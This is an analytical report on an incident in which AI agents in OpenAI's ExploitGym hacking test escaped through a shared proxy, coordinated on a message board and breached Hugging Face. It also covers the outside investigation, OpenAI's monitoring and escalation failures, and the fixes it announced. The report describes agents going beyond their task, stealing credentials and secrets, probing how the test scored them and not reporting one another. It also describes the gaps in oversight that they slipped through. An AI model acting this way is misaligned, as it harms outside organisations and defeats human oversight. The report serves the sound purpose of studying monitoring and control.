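The team from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. For the first two, it had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agents had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The team also had 1.2 million entries from the board. Most were fragments of files, and together the entries made up about 70,000 messages and files.

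To check whether transcripts were missing, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other investigators could use the same check whenever they have two separate records of the same agents.

About 1,200 agents used the board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face could not determine their motive from its own logs and had inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. The investigators learned from the agents' written reasoning that they mainly wanted to find out how the test would score them. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags and could have passed by submitting them, but they wrongly expected a grader to check their transcripts for cheating.

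The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did. A company therefore can't rely on one agent to report another.

The records left some basic facts uncertain. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once, and activity had dropped well before Hugging Face cut off access. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the team had to estimate them. Besides the falsified passages described earlier, many transcripts had small gaps, partly because the agents' containers had restarted.

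The investigators used about $400,000 in computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the material. The same model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. They checked some of its work by hand and found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

#### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the team on seven questions about the models' behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The team could not question the main model or collect data from OpenAI's systems directly.

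OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to thirty. The investigators took no payment but accepted the computing credits. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement calls as they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report discloses.

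These terms give more reason to doubt that the report is complete than to doubt its findings, several of which were embarrassing for OpenAI. Axios describes the investigation as covering only a narrow slice of the episode. The public still depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the decisions that matter most to a study of monitoring, such as letting the run continue on 27 June.

### Failures to collect, to detect and to escalate

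This case included three kinds of failure, each with a different remedy: failing to record an event, failing to notice it in the records, and noticing it but failing to act.

| Failure | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| To collect | No times for individual actions in the transcripts; gaps after restarts; a shared credential that could not identify which agent had made a request | No record of the agents' work on the outside sandbox until staff recovered its logs |
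| To detect | No published alert from 8 to 18 July, while agents used Artifactory to reach the internet | Signals from several tools that nobody combined in time |
| To escalate | The run continued after 27 June; leaders did not know about the message board on 5 July | Alerts with too low a severity; probably slow paging at the weekend |

The gaps in data collection made the investigations slower and less certain, but they don't explain why the attack went on for days. OpenAI had stored the agents' messages, actions and reasoning but had not read most of it, because its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding agents rather than on research tests like ExploitGym.

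OpenAI's most damaging failure was probably in escalation. On 27 June, someone at the company already knew that agents in a hacking test were communicating through a shared service and using it to reach other systems. Stopping that run would not have been enough, because the agents found a new way out soon after the July restart. Someone also needed the authority to keep the tests off until OpenAI replaced the shared proxy. The SANS article describes a post-mortem that recommends naming a person responsible for each agent and authorising shutdowns in advance. An on-call responder at a weekend would then not have to decide alone whether to interrupt an expensive experiment.

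### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI has announced changes that address both detection and escalation:

- **Common monitoring.** Research systems will all record a basic set of events, including identity requests, network activity and changes to the systems that manage machines.
- **Host sensors.** More machines will have sensors that look for unusual activity and attempts to gain extra privileges.
- **Decoys and probes.** OpenAI is adding decoys, and automated tests will regularly check whether the controls still work.
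- **Monitoring of written reasoning.** Models will review the reasoning and actions of agents during training and tests. OpenAI wants this to cover every job in which a model has tools.
- **Paging.** The system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after it surfaces concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour.
- **A 30-minute rule.** If the paged teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

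OpenAI is also building tools that can stop every run of a test at once, and may stop a test automatically if nobody answers a page. It plans to define in advance which behaviour staff must escalate and who can decide to pause a test.

The host sensors themselves will need protection, because the agents obtained sensor credentials on 19 July. The common monitoring should help with attribution, but only if each agent also has its own identity.

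OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule as part of its monitoring of reasoning. If the rule had also covered the identity alert at 12:03, staff would have had to pause the tests by 12:33, or by 13:03 if the notification had taken another 30 minutes. Either deadline would have been at least 100 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

The rule might not have worked on 27 June. The responders quickly found an explanation for the port sweep, and under pressure a team could easily mistake an explained alert for a false one. The alert was correct, because the agents were using the proxy to reach other systems. The rule should require a pause unless staff can show that the agent was allowed to do what it did.

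#### Would the new monitoring have given a day's warning?

OpenAI says that its current monitoring of reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began with access to the first private files at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have had to come before 04:38 on 10 July.

| Time (UTC) | Activity | Time before the breach |
|---|---|---|
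| 8 July, 00:06 | An agent reaches an outside website through the rebuilt proxy | About 77 hours |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents begin to use a new message board | About 61 hours |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents run code in the outside sandbox, by OpenAI's account | About 44 hours |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials and shares them | About 19 hours |

OpenAI's claim that a monitor could have detected the agents in time is believable. Three of these events happened early enough, and the agents wrote openly about finding one another and looking for ways to cheat, so a monitor had plenty of evidence. A monitor that reacted only to the Hugging Face credentials would have been too late to support the claim, although 19 hours of warning would still have been useful.

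This judgement is still made in hindsight, because OpenAI developed its current monitoring knowing what these agents had done. OpenAI says that hindsight improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour, but gives no false-alarm rate for the system. Nearly every agent in a hacking test writes about attacks, so the monitor has to distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anything else. ExploitGym involved tens of thousands of agents. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 runs, it would produce 200 false alerts, and staff might start to dismiss them.

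A page to staff would also have prevented the breach only if someone had acted on it. The responders on 27 June had two weeks' warning rather than one day's and already knew about the message board, but the breach still happened. OpenAI could make its claim easier to judge by publishing how often the monitor pages staff during ordinary ExploitGym runs, how often staff then pause a run, and how well the monitor detects incidents its designers had not seen.
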